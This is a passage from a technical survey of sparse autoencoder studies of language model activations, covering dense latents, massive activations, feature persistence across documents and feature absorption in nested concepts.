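| Context-binding | A main idea of the current text | More than 75% of changes under steering go the right way |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | More than 0.2 of the encoder weight lies in ten such directions |
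| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens most promoted, or most suppressed, share a first character |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Part of speech predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 |
| Principal-component | The direction of greatest variance | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

**Position latents** are the most convincing case of a dense feature among the six classes. The researchers measured distances from the last full stop, the last newline and the start of the text in 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens, and these latents stood out clearly from the rest. The paragraph latents did not respond to newlines that the researchers had added only for formatting, so they seem to track real paragraph breaks. Sentence and paragraph latents are hard to separate because full stops and newlines tend to occur together. A model always needs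 some information about position (the length of the sentence so far, for example, helps it predict a full stop), and Gao and colleagues found position latents in a different model.

Some latents in the middle layers, called context-binding latents, fire on long runs of tokens and respond to different things in different texts. One pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers suggest that such a pair works like a register that tracks which idea is currently active.

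They tested this by steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations while the model writes. For each pair, Gemma continued a text three times, once unaltered, once steered towards the first latent, and once steered towards the second. Another language model then judged whether each continuation was more like passages from the same text where the first latent had fired or passages where the second had, or whether it was unclear. When steering changed the verdict, they counted how often the change was towards the intended latent. One pair in layer 12 reached 76.5% and one in layer 13 reached 81.5%, compared with about 50% if steering had no consistent effect. They required at least 40 changes per pair, so chance would typically move a score by about 8 percentage points or less. Scores this high are therefore unlikely to be luck, even after some allowance for picking the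 best pairs.

It is harder to show that the meaning depends on the text. For the 11 best pairs, the judge rated 2% to 5% of continuations unclear when comparing them with passages from the same text, but 53% to 80% when comparing them with passages from other texts. Passages from other texts are about other subjects, so the comparison would be difficult even if the latent had a single abstract meaning. The researchers acknowledge that they can't exclude such a meaning. If the register interpretation is right, these directions aren't features in the usual sense, in which a direction represents the same property wherever it appears.

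**Nullspace.** At the end of a language model, the unembedding matrix converts activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Some directions barely affect these scores, although they account for much of the activations' total length. At layer 25, only 0.4% of all latents passed the test for alignment with the ten directions that affect the scores least. Three quarters of these latents were dense, and they made up 40% of the layer's dense latents.

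Such a direction can still affect predictions through normalization. Before the unembedding, Gemma rescales each activation vector $h$ to a fixed length:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions. Adding length in a direction that the unembedding ignores makes the other components smaller after rescaling. The scores move closer together, so the prediction becomes less certain (higher entropy). When the researchers removed the information along individual nullspace latents, entropy changed much more for some of them than for 50 randomly chosen latents. Removing one pair lowered the entropy, and the effect shrank substantially when they held the rescaling factor fixed, as expected if the pair acts through rescaling. The pair's combined activity also closely followed the model's entropy from token to token. Other nullspace latents had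 almost no effect on entropy, so the class describes their location but not their function.

**Alphabet.** At layer 25, 114 latents promoted or suppressed tokens with a particular first letter. A latent for R fired on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affected most began with R. Only 21 of the 114 were dense, but these made up a fifth of the layer's dense latents. Many of the others were narrower, such as one for tokens beginning with "br", which fired on 0.6% of tokens. The researchers attribute this variation to feature splitting. If so, a letter latent's density depends partly on how finely the SAE divides the alphabet.

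**Meaningful-word latents.** The researchers used about 200,000 tokens with part-of-speech labels to test whether the labels predict when these latents fire. The AUC here is the average of the share of firing tokens that have the label and the share of non-firing tokens that lack it. Guessing gives 0.5. Many dense latents in early layers reached about 0.8 for the broad class of meaningful words, while verbs alone predicted firing less well.

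One pair of dense latents pointing in opposite directions covered most of the first principal component. The other dense latents did not lie largely within even the first five components, although an SAE might be expected to spend many dense latents on the few directions with the most variance. Changing the SAE's width or L0 did not remove the aligned latents or add many more. These latents have no ready interpretation.

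The classes cover fewer than half of the dense latents. The tests are also fairly loose, and some latents pass more than one.

### From early layers to late ones

The kinds of dense latent change with depth. Latents for meaningful words and for position within a sentence or paragraph are mostly in the early layers, while latents for position in the whole text occur throughout the model. Context-binding latents appear in the middle layers. The late layers have mainly nullspace and alphabet latents, which help control the output rather than describe the text.

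The share of latents that are dense is nearly constant from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers. The first five layers have brief spikes in the number of latents just above 5% or 10% density, but none at 20% or 30%. The researchers attribute this mostly to variation in SAE training.

They also compared the subspaces spanned by dense latents (those with a density above 20%) in different layers. Layers 0 to 4 shared one subspace, and layers 10 to 22 shared another. The last few layers differed sharply from both. Subspaces of randomly chosen non-dense latents were almost perpendicular from layer to layer. Each layer's SAE was trained separately, so the agreement within each group of layers is good evidence that the dense subspace comes from the model rather than from SAE training. The removal experiment tested the last layer, which is unusual because it has more dense latents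 than most layers and different kinds of them.

### Massive activations and outlier dimensions

Researchers have known for longer that some individual coordinates of the residual stream take extreme values. These coordinates differ from dense latents, whose directions can combine many coordinates.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes single activation values that exceed 100 and are around 1,000 or more times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. These massive activations occurred in only two coordinates, on the first token and on the first full stop or newline, so a text had at most four. Their values hardly varied from text to text. Setting them to zero reduced average accuracy on a set of benchmarks from 69% to 37%, but setting them to their average values changed almost nothing, so they act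 as constants that the model's performance depends on.

Unlike a dense feature, a massive activation occurs on very few tokens but is extremely strong. This violates the toy model's assumption that feature strengths are bounded. A random direction in LLaMA2-7B's 4,096 dimensions has a component of about 1/64 along any one coordinate, so a value of 2,600 would cause interference of about 40. That is roughly twice the length of an ordinary token's activation vector, if the ordinary values follow a Gaussian. However, the interference affects only a few tokens, and Sun and colleagues suggest that massive activations occur on tokens with little meaning of their own.

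It is unclear whether models need massive activations. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced them to one or two early blocks that add the extreme values and a few late blocks that cancel them. They found that arranging normalization differently suppresses massive activations without making the model worse at predicting text. But in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), two small models with a separate, protected channel for their output developed massive activations inside that channel. The results are compatible if models need some constant of this kind but can get it another way in a suitable architecture.

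Outlier dimensions are closer to dense features. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) defines them as coordinates with extreme values on most inputs, and finds that they push predictions towards frequent words. When a less frequent word is appropriate, the remaining dimensions outweigh them. Removing outlier dimensions clearly harms performance, according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). They are distinct from massive activations. Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which contained massive activations.

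An SAE's bias can absorb the constant part of an outlier dimension, so a coordinate that is always large doesn't necessarily produce a dense latent. Outlier dimensions and dense latents may still be related, because dense latents are unusually similar in direction to the SAE's bias. Some dense latents may adjust a constant offset rather than represent a property of the text.

Extreme values also make principal components harder to interpret. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) finds that in models whose middle layers have very large activations, one or two components explain 50% to 90% of the variance in those layers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, values reach about 8,000. Llama 3 8B, whose values grow gradually to 30 or 40, needs hundreds of components. In models like Qwen2.5-1.5B, the leading component may mainly reflect a few unusual tokens.

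### How much the SAE contributes

Some dense latents are probably artifacts of the SAE. The researchers who ran the removal experiment suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features, which a badly chosen L0 might cause. Gao and colleagues found that dense latents started to become common in SAEs for GPT-2 Small with 256 active latents per token, and were much more common with 512. GPT-2 Small has only 768 dimensions, so an SAE with that many active latents can reconstruct activations well by approximating principal component analysis, which does not involve sparsity.

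*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* covers more than 600 SAEs. In the most extreme case, a JumpReLU SAE for a Pythia language model, 10.18% of latents fired on more than 90% of tokens. Its L0 must therefore be at least 9% of its width, or about 375 active latents per token even at the smallest width in the main comparison, 4,096. This SAE isn't sparse in any useful sense, and its dense latents are weak evidence about Pythia. It is also far from typical, since the median share of latents that fire this often was between 0.02% and 0.04%.

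Whether an SAE has an almost always active latent depends on the type of SAE. In the median ReLU, Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, the most frequent latent fired on about 99% of inputs or more. In the median TopK SAE, it fired on only about 60%. The model's features don't depend on which type of SAE is used to study it, so the density of an individual latent is a poor estimate of how often a feature is present.

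Smith and colleagues found that denser latents had lower interpretability scores at every level of sparsity they tried. This would follow if dense latents were mixtures. But researchers usually interpret a latent by comparing texts on which it fires with texts on which it doesn't. This works badly for a latent that tracks something with no particular subject matter, such as output entropy, so a low score may reflect the method as much as the latent.

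### Whether dense features get their own dimensions

The toy model either gives each always-active feature its own dimension or drops it. If real networks do the same, dense features should occupy a small subspace, and sparse features should lie outside it.

Gemma could easily keep its dense latents in separate dimensions from its sparse features. The 21 dense alphabet latents are a fifth of the dense latents at layer 25, so there are roughly 105 in total. If most of them form opposite pairs, they span a little over 50 dimensions, or about 2% of the 2,304 available. They account for at least ten of the latents active on an average token, so keeping them separate would prevent a lot of interference with the sparse features.

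The opposite pairs are ambiguous evidence. If each pair represents one signed variable, such as position, then that variable has its own line, as predicted. But the toy model also places *different* features at opposite ends of a line, which does no harm if they never fire together. Some pairs look more like this second case. In one early-layer pair, one latent fired mainly on words with a lot of meaning and the other on proper nouns and function words, which are separate categories rather than two ends of a scale.

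A proper test would measure how much the directions of sparse features overlap with the dense subspace. The nullspace figures are the closest to such a test. At layer 25, 99.6% of latents have little of their encoder weight in the ten neglected directions. But a random direction in 2,304 dimensions would have a component of only about 0.07 there, well below the cutoff of 0.2, so the result could be due to chance. Results from Anthropic's transcoder suggest overlap instead, because its dense latents for content words, newlines and commas had similarities of about 0.5 with one another. However, these latents write to many layers, so their directions can't be compared directly with those of single-layer features.

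SAEs may be unable to identify individual dense features, even when they find the subspace those features occupy. In *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, SAEs trained with different random seeds found the same dense subspace but different latents within it. Sparsity normally lets an SAE pick out individual directions, because any other choice of axes would need more active latents. When features are active nearly all the time, rotated axes reconstruct the activations just as well and need few or no extra active latents.

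## Features that stay active across a document

A feature for French text would be active on nearly every token of a French novel and on almost none of an English one. The toy model has no features like this because its inputs are sampled independently, so a feature that is active on one input is no more likely to be active on the next.

Independence makes a definite prediction about how long a feature stays active. Suppose a feature fires on a fraction $f$ of tokens, independently each time. Once it has fired, the chance that it also fires on the next token is $f$, the chance that it fires on the next two is $f^2$, and so on. The average run of consecutive active tokens therefore has a length of

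$$1 + f + f^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-f}$$

If a feature fired independently at each token, its runs would average 1.01 tokens if it fired on 1% of tokens, and only 1.4 if it fired on 30%. For the 1% feature, the chance that a run reaches five tokens would be one in 100 million, so even fairly short runs are enough to refute independence over time.

Some features are likely to stay active for long runs of tokens, because writers seldom change language in the middle of a sentence and a speaker's turn usually lasts for many tokens. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2025) models language as the product of high-level variables, such as topic and intent, which stay nearly the same throughout a text, and low-level variables, such as a word's grammatical gender, which belong to a single token. In a sentence about photosynthesis, a feature for plant biology should be active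 throughout, while a feature for plural nouns should be active only on words such as "plants". This division is an assumption, and some variables, such as whether a token is inside a quotation, fall between the two.

### How much an activation shares with its context

*Priors in Time* measures how strongly activations in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B depend on earlier tokens. It calculates how much of the current activation's variance lies in the subspace spanned by the preceding tokens' activations. With 500 tokens of context, this share is up to 80%.

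Part of this 80% would occur without any persistence. Five hundred vectors can span 500 dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would contain about 22% of the variance in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. Activations from unrelated texts would capture more than random directions do, because activations tend to vary along the same few directions whatever the text. The calculation also uses the current activation to choose the best combination of earlier ones, so the 80% doesn't mean that the context predicts 80% of what comes next.

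They also used many texts to estimate the intrinsic dimension of the activations at each position. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent ways an activation can vary locally. It rose steadily with position, but was nearly constant for an artificial signal whose statistics didn't change over time. The researchers treat it as an approximate count of the concepts needed to describe an activation. If they are right, more features are active late in a text than early on. This is plausible, since a model that has processed several paragraphs of a story can represent characters and a setting as well as a topic.

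But intrinsic dimension can differ from the number of active features. On/off features add nothing to the local dimension, however many are active, while a single feature manifold can add several dimensions. The result suggests that the sparsity level is not constant, but a direct count of active features at each position would be stronger evidence.

### The prior over time in a sparse autoencoder

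A standard SAE encodes every token separately. For a text of $T$ tokens, its training loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - \hat{h}_t \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(f_t)$$

where $f_t$ contains the latents on token $t$ and $R$ is the sparsity penalty. Read as a prior, like the penalty in Olshausen and Field's sparse coding, the second term becomes

$$P(f_1, \dots, f_T) \propto e^{-\lambda \sum_t R(f_t)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda R(f_t)}$$

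The prior has one factor per token, so tokens are independent under it. All the factors have the same form, so the distribution of active latents is also the same at every position. *Priors in Time* reaches the same result for TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, because their limits on the number of active latents are also sums over tokens.

The sparsity penalty in a standard SAE neither favors nor discourages persistent latents, because one latent active for 100 tokens adds as much to it as 100 equally strong latents active for one token each. Persistent latents in such an SAE are therefore good evidence about the model's activations.

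A standard SAE can still make features look less persistent than they are. Suppose the activations near some point vary in $m$ independent directions, but the SAE can use only $K < m$ latents at a time. A fixed set of $K$ latents can reproduce variation in only $K$ directions, so the SAE has to use different latents for different points to reconstruct all the nearby activations accurately. The paper calls this support switching. As a result, two consecutive tokens can have similar activations but share few latents, and a latent for a topic may switch off while the topic feature is still active. The proof requires accurate reconstruction, but real SAEs leave some error and can avoid some switching by ignoring directions with little variation.

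The researchers also split the activations along each text into a slowly changing part and a quickly changing part with equal energy, to test which part standard SAEs capture better. Across three kinds of standard SAE, the latents' similarity to the slow part was 0.35 to 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.54 for the fast part. Standard SAEs therefore represent slow information, but not as well as fast information.

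### Persistence and depth

One can also look for persistence without an SAE. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, use the autocorrelation of a layer's activations,

$$c(\tau) = E\left[h_{T-\tau} \cdot h_T\right]$$

after subtracting the mean and rescaling so that the average squared length is 1. The lag $\tau$ is the distance between two tokens. A feature that is active on both tokens, in the same direction, raises $c(\tau)$. If the activations simply recorded which token was present, $c(\tau)$ would measure how much more often than chance the same token appears at both positions.

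They first tried the measure on artificial text whose underlying variables they knew. Each text starts as a single symbol. A fixed set of rules replaces every symbol with a pair, and five rounds of this produce 32 tokens. A hidden symbol one level above the tokens covers two of them, a symbol two levels above covers four, and so on. In a five-layer transformer trained on this text, the autocorrelation in layer 4 fell in steps, by a factor of 7 after lag 3 and a factor of 13 after lag 7. These are the distances at which symbols covering four and eight tokens should stop contributing. Between lags 4 and 7, a single hidden symbol accounted for 74% to 83% of the autocorrelation. The steps appeared one at a time during training, as the network learned each level. These results come from one set of rules and one training run.

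Autocorrelation can also arise without persistent features. Before training, the same network had a positive autocorrelation that grew with depth and didn't depend on the lag. Untrained attention averages almost evenly over the context, so all positions share a component, which training removed.

Cagnetta and Acevedo compared autocorrelation with the persistence of SAE latents on real text, using five models with 160 million to 9 billion parameters. They took the 1,000 most active latents in each layer and averaged the length of each latent's runs, meaning stretches of consecutive tokens on which it fired. In the first layer, almost every latent fired for one token at a time. Persistence grew with depth in all five models, mostly in the first half of the layers, and levelled off or fell slightly in the last quarter. Layers with more persistent latents also had more autocorrelation. The correlation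 between the two measures ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model, the dataset and the type of average.

Latents that fire more often have longer runs by chance, so the researchers checked whether frequency could explain why runs lengthen with depth in Gemma 2 2B. At every layer, the selected latents fired on an average of 3% to 7% of tokens, which would produce average runs of 1.03 to 1.08 tokens if each firing were independent. Shuffling tokens across the whole dataset gave runs of that length. Shuffling them only within each text, which preserves how often each latent fires in that text, gave average runs of 1.1 to 1.3 tokens. In the original order, the average rose from 1.1 tokens in the first layer to 1.8 deeper in the model. Frequency therefore explains little of the growth with depth.

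The two kinds of shuffling would give the same result if latents fired equally often in every text. By the formula for independent firing, a run length of 1.3 corresponds to a density of about 23%. The conversion is rough because 1.3 is an average over many latents, but it suggests that latents with an average density of a few percent can be several times denser in the texts where they occur.

An average run of 1.8 tokens is still short for features that are supposed to track a topic. Fewer than 1% of the latents in any layer had average runs of more than 25 tokens. These numbers probably understate persistence, since a latent may drop below its threshold for a single token and then return. Ignoring these one-token gaps raised the mean persistence by 10% to 44%, depending on the layer. The analysis also covers only the most active latents, and rarer ones could differ in persistence.

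### Removing persistent latents

To test whether persistent latents contribute to autocorrelation, Cagnetta and Acevedo took the 500 longest runs among a layer's 400 most persistent latents, with at most two runs per latent. In each run, they removed the latent's direction from the activations of every token except the last, and measured how much the average autocorrelation with the last token changed. The table gives the percentage change on the Pile, a large collection of English text.

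| Model | One persistent latent | Three persistent latents | All active latents | One non-persistent latent | One persistent latent, measured just after its run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −3.9 | −7.5 | −58.8 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −3.2 | −6.2 | −53.0 | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| Pythia-160M | −12.2 | −18.0 | −43.7 | −0.7 | −8.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | −4.4 | −5.6 | −68.1 | −0.1 | −2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | −6.8 | −20.3 | −65.8 | −0.2 | −4.2 |

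A drop in the first column is close to guaranteed. The persistent latent is active on both the altered tokens and the last one, so its direction normally adds to their dot product, and removing it lowers that product. The non-persistent latent was active at the start of the run but not throughout, so it contributed much less. It was also weaker. In Gemma 2 9B, removing it took away about a quarter as much of the activation's squared length as removing the persistent latent did, but this difference is too small to explain the near-zero effects by itself.

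Even one of the most persistent latents accounts for only a few percent of the autocorrelation in most models, so persistence is spread over many latents. The last column also suggests that some persistence is not visible from when latents fire. In Pythia, removing the latent's direction lowered the autocorrelation with the first token after the run by 8.4%, even though the latent did not fire on that token. The direction evidently still carried some signal there.

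### How long the signal lasts

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this remaining signal directly. Let $p_j(t)$ be the projection of the activation at token $t$ onto the decoder direction of latent $j$, and let $\bar p_j$ be its average over all tokens. They define

$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{E[p_j(t+\tau) \mid j \text{ active at } t] - \bar p_j}{E[p_j(t) \mid j \text{ active at } t] - \bar p_j}$$

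A value of 1 means the whole increase remains $\tau$ tokens later, and 0 means the projection has returned to its average. The measure doesn't require the latent to fire again, so it is less sensitive to support switching than a count of consecutive firings.

They applied it to SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, using natural documents and a control made by joining sentences from different documents. The control keeps each sentence intact but breaks the continuity between sentences. The signal declined roughly as $\tau^{-0.32}$ in natural documents and $\tau^{-0.9}$ in the control. By these fits, about 23% of the signal at lag 1 remains at lag 100 in natural documents, compared with less than 2% in the control. Most of the long-range persistence therefore depends on staying within the same document.

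The measure doesn't show that the same feature stays active, because related features may have overlapping directions. After a latent for telescopes fires, for example, other astronomy features could keep the projection high even if none of the later text is about telescopes.

The researchers also measured how much reconstruction accuracy a standard SAE loses by ignoring earlier tokens. They added a multiple of each latent's earlier activation to the SAE's reconstruction of the current token and learned the best multiplier for each latent. Using activations from one token earlier removed 0.4% to 0.9% of the reconstruction error, and the benefit shrank at longer lags. Activations from the shuffled documents didn't help. The effect is small, presumably because the model has already copied relevant context into the current activation, where a standard SAE can capture it.

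### Building time into the autoencoder

*Priors in Time* proposes Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into a predictable part and a novel part. An attention layer builds the predictable part from earlier tokens, and an ordinary sparse code describes the novel part, so only the novel part has to be sparse. The code for the predictable part scored 0.75 for similarity with the slowly changing part of the activations, about twice the score of standard SAEs, and in stories it grouped tokens by event. It used many latents at once, but they varied together, with an effective rank of only 20 to 30, compared with about 400 for the novel part.

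The predictable part made up 74% to 81% of the reconstruction's length but accounted for only 11% to 17% of the variance, while the novel part accounted for about 65%. Much of what an activation shares with its context may therefore be nearly constant, and a bias can subtract a constant without affecting interference.

In the original experiments, the method reconstructed activations as well as standard SAEs did. It did worse than a BatchTopK SAE in a comparison by Luo and colleagues, even though its attention layer added more than a billion parameters. With half as much training data, it explained 62% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B's activations, compared with 73% for the BatchTopK SAE.

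The Temporal SAE of Bhalla and colleagues keeps a sparse code throughout but reserves 20% of its latents for high-level information. An extra loss term encourages these latents to have similar values on adjacent tokens and different values across texts. Simple classifiers could then identify a text's subject, or which exam question a token came from, much more accurately than with standard SAEs, and could identify parts of speech about as well. The activations therefore contained slowly changing information that standard SAEs had represented poorly.

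A Temporal SAE can't show how many features persist, because the researchers chose the 20% share and the loss imposed the persistence. Luo and colleagues measured how long the signal lasted for latents in the two groups and found no clear difference.

Their own Persistent SAE learns a separate timescale for each latent. Each latent has a state $s_j$, which combines its previous state with its new activation $a_j$:

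$$s_j(t) = \lambda_j\, s_j(t-1) + (1-\lambda_j)\, a_j(t)$$

The decoder reads the states. A coefficient $\lambda_j$ near 0 makes a latent depend almost entirely on the current token, and one near 1 gives it a long memory. The loss doesn't directly reward persistence, so $\lambda_j$ grows only if a longer memory helps reconstruction. Most coefficients were small, and only a few latents were slow. In Pythia-160M, the median was about 0.13 and the 95th percentile about 0.45. The distribution barely changed with the starting values or the length of the training texts. Median coefficients were generally higher in larger models.

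Even the slow latents have states that decay quickly. At a coefficient of 0.45, a state loses more than half its value with each token. A latent for cosmology in Gemma 2 2B had a coefficient of 0.918, which gives a half-life of about eight tokens. A state that decays this fast can't carry a topic across hundreds of tokens unless the latent keeps firing. Slow latents still seem to follow topics. When the researchers joined passages on different subjects, a classifier identified the current subject with an AUC of 0.80 using only the slowest 1% of Gemma's latents, compared with 0.83 using all latents and 0.56 using a random 1%.

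Persistent SAEs also show that a count of active latents can be ambiguous, since L0 for the same activations could be 20 or 560 depending on the cutoff for counting a latent as active. About 22 latents received new activation on each token, but the states had about 480 nonzero entries for Pythia and 560 for Gemma, most of them faint remnants of earlier firings. Keeping only the 80 largest states left the reconstruction essentially unchanged, and keeping only 20 reduced the explained variance in Gemma from 73% to 69%.

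### Whether persistence is a problem for superposition

The interference formula doesn't involve time, so how long a feature has been active doesn't affect interference. Persistence is therefore compatible with what superposition requires, even though it doesn't match the toy model's data.

Averages over many texts can still understate the interference within some of them. In the earlier example, 10,000 features in 500 dimensions each fire on 0.1% of tokens, so on average ten are active at once and the interference is 0.08. If all of these features concern technical subjects and occur in only one text out of ten, then within those texts each feature fires on 1% of tokens, 100 are active at once, and the interference is 0.26. Each feature's density and the average L0 over all texts are unchanged.

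For this to happen, features have to cluster in the same texts. If they persisted independently of one another, the number active on a given token would vary no more than in the toy model. Real features probably do cluster. Luo and colleagues found groups of latents, for subjects such as sport, clinical studies and family, that fired near one another far more often than they would by chance. Nested concepts would add more correlations. The low densities that SAE studies report are averages over many texts, and a particular text could still have many features active together.

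Persistence also affects how well later layers can remove interference. Suppose a layer estimates a topic feature by averaging its projection over 100 tokens, and the interference on each token is 0.26. If the interfering features changed independently from token to token, averaging would reduce the interference to 0.026. If a quarter of the variance came from features that stayed active throughout, about 0.13 would remain. But persistence makes it easier to read a feature that appears on a single token, since a layer could remove the persistent interference by subtracting the average of the preceding tokens.

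If the number of active features rose steadily as a text got longer, the problem for the theory would be more serious. The width a layer needs grows with that number, so a layer wide enough for the first paragraph might be too narrow for the tenth. The growth in intrinsic dimension suggests such an increase. However, a transformer doesn't have to carry all earlier information forward, because attention can retrieve it from earlier tokens when needed. Cagnetta and Acevedo's network also discarded information that it had summarized. Its second layer represented a hidden symbol covering two tokens only until it had computed the symbol covering four, which then largely replaced the first.

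## Nested concepts and the independence assumption

Features related to sport tend to fire in the same texts, as do features related to clinical studies, but any one of them can fire without the others. Nested concepts depend on each other more strictly. Every Labrador is a dog, so a feature for Labradors should fire only when the feature for dogs does. The toy model has no such pairs because its features fire independently.

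### How often nested features fire together

Suppose a parent feature fires on 25% of inputs and a child feature on 5%, never without the parent. If they were independent, they would fire together on 0.25 × 0.05 = 1.25% of inputs. They actually do so on 5%, four times as often. For on/off features with frequencies $p$ and $q$, the correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{both}) - pq}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}} = \frac{0.05 - 0.0125}{\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}} \approx 0.40$$

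No pair with these frequencies could have a higher correlation, since two features can't fire together more often than the rarer one fires.

Sibling concepts violate independence in the other direction. An animal can't be both a bird and a fish, so the two features should never describe the same animal.

| Pair | Frequencies | Together if independent | Together in fact | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
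| Parent and child | 25% and 5% | 1.25% | 5% | 0.40 |
| Parent and a much rarer child | 25% and 0.05% | 0.0125% | 0.05% | 0.04 |
| Two siblings | 5% and 5% | 0.25% | 0% | −0.05 |

The correlation coefficient is a poor measure of this kind of dependence. The rare child in the second row can't fire without its parent, yet their correlation is only 0.04. A search for strongly correlated pairs would miss most cases of a rare concept inside a common one.

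Nesting and exclusion also make the number of active features more variable. If five siblings, each active on 5% of inputs, divide the parent's inputs among them, then each input activates either the parent and one sibling or none of the six features. The average number of active features is 0.5, the same as if the six were independent, but all six are inactive on 75% of inputs instead of 58%.

Exclusion helps superposition, because siblings that never fire together can share a dimension without interfering. But a parent and child with overlapping directions interfere every time the child fires.

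Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, measured a related dependence in text. They used WordNet, a database that arranges English words by "is a" relations, and counted how often pairs of words appear near each other compared with chance. The excess over chance fell roughly exponentially with the number of steps between the words in the hierarchy. By their fitted curve, words one step apart appear together about 1.8 times as often as expected by chance, and words two steps apart, such as siblings, about 1.2 times. Features for birds and fish may therefore exclude each other on a single token and still tend to fire in the same passage.

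### How a sparsity penalty leads to absorption

Suppose the parent and child have perpendicular unit directions $f_0$ and $f_1$, and each has a strength of 1 when active. The activations are then $f_0$ on 20% of inputs, $f_0 + f_1$ on 5%, and zero on the rest. An SAE with one latent per feature reconstructs them exactly, with an average of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 active latents.

A different pair of latents reconstructs the data equally well and is sparser. The child's latent can output $f_0 + f_1$ by itself, and the parent's latent can stay inactive whenever the child fires. The average number of active latents then falls to 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) identified this effect and named it absorption.

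They also proved that absorption lowers an L1 penalty. In their proof, a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 measures how much of the parent's direction the child's latent has absorbed. Reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$, while the penalty in this example is $0.30 - 0.05\,\delta$, so it is lowest at full absorption. The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer as it absorbs, which by itself reduces an L1 penalty. Many SAEs fix every decoder direction at length 1. The penalty on an input with both features is then $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls, from 2 to about 1.41. Full absorption therefore lowers the total penalty from 0.30 to 0.27 instead of 0.25, so the conclusion still holds.

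Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. One feature fired on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When all four were independent, the SAE learned each one perfectly. When one of the rarer features could fire only with the common one, the SAE learned exactly the absorbed solution and still represented the two independent features correctly. Four features fit in 50 dimensions without superposition, so nesting alone is enough to cause absorption.

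Absorption was only partial in less tidy data. When the parent's strength varied, its latent fired at only 0.22 on inputs where both features had a strength of 1, and did not fire when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. When the child could fire without the parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 alongside the child.

Absorption also occurred in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty. On average, 2.14 of the 12 features in its data were active per input, but the SAE could use an average of only two latents per input. Absorption reduces the average number of latents needed to 1.9, just under that limit. The experiment does not show whether a BatchTopK SAE would still absorb features if the limit were above 2.14.

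Absorption biases SAE measurements of sparsity by making general features look rarer than they are. In the example, the parent feature has a density of 25%, but its latent has a density of only 20%. If the children covered all of the parent's inputs, the parent's latent would never fire, and the SAE would have split the concept completely. Absorption also reduces the number of active latents, so a token that activates a chain of four nested features might need only one. It doesn't change the sum of squared strengths, which determines interference. An absorbing latent with a direction of length 1 has a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, whose square equals the sum of the two squares it replaces.

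### First letters in real models

Spelling gives a clean test of absorption in a language model because researchers can look up a token's first letter. "Starts with S" is a parent of every word that begins with S. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples of words with their first letters and asked for the first letter of another word. They trained a linear probe (a simple classifier on the activations) for each letter and looked for the matching latents in SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection for the Gemma 2 models.

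No SAE's latents identified first letters as well as the probes did. One latent in layer 3 seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1). But it did not fire on "short", where a latent specific to that word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of the S direction.

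Removing the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other latent. Removing only the part of that latent outside the probe's direction had no significant effect. The model was therefore using the S direction on "short", even though the latent for S did not activate.

To count such cases, they looked for tokens on which the probe was right and all the main latents for the letter were silent. They counted a token as absorbed if one other latent had some alignment with the probe and a much larger effect on the answer than any other latent. By this measure, they found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds for Gemma 2 2B and smaller sets for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Absorption was more common in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0, and showed no obvious pattern across layers.

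These rates are probably too low, because the measure does not count partial absorption or cases where several latents share the parent's direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where attention has already moved the letter to the position of the answer. However, first letters may be unusually prone to absorption, since each letter has many child words with their own tokens, so the rates are a weak guide to concepts such as "animal".

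### How models lay out hierarchies

Evidence about how a model arranges nested concepts can also come from the model's own vectors, without an SAE. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied the unembedding of Gemma 2B, which has one vector per token, after whitening it. Their starting point is a requirement on the vector for "animal": adding it to the activations should make animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds. Every animal word must then have the same projection onto it. It follows that

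$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

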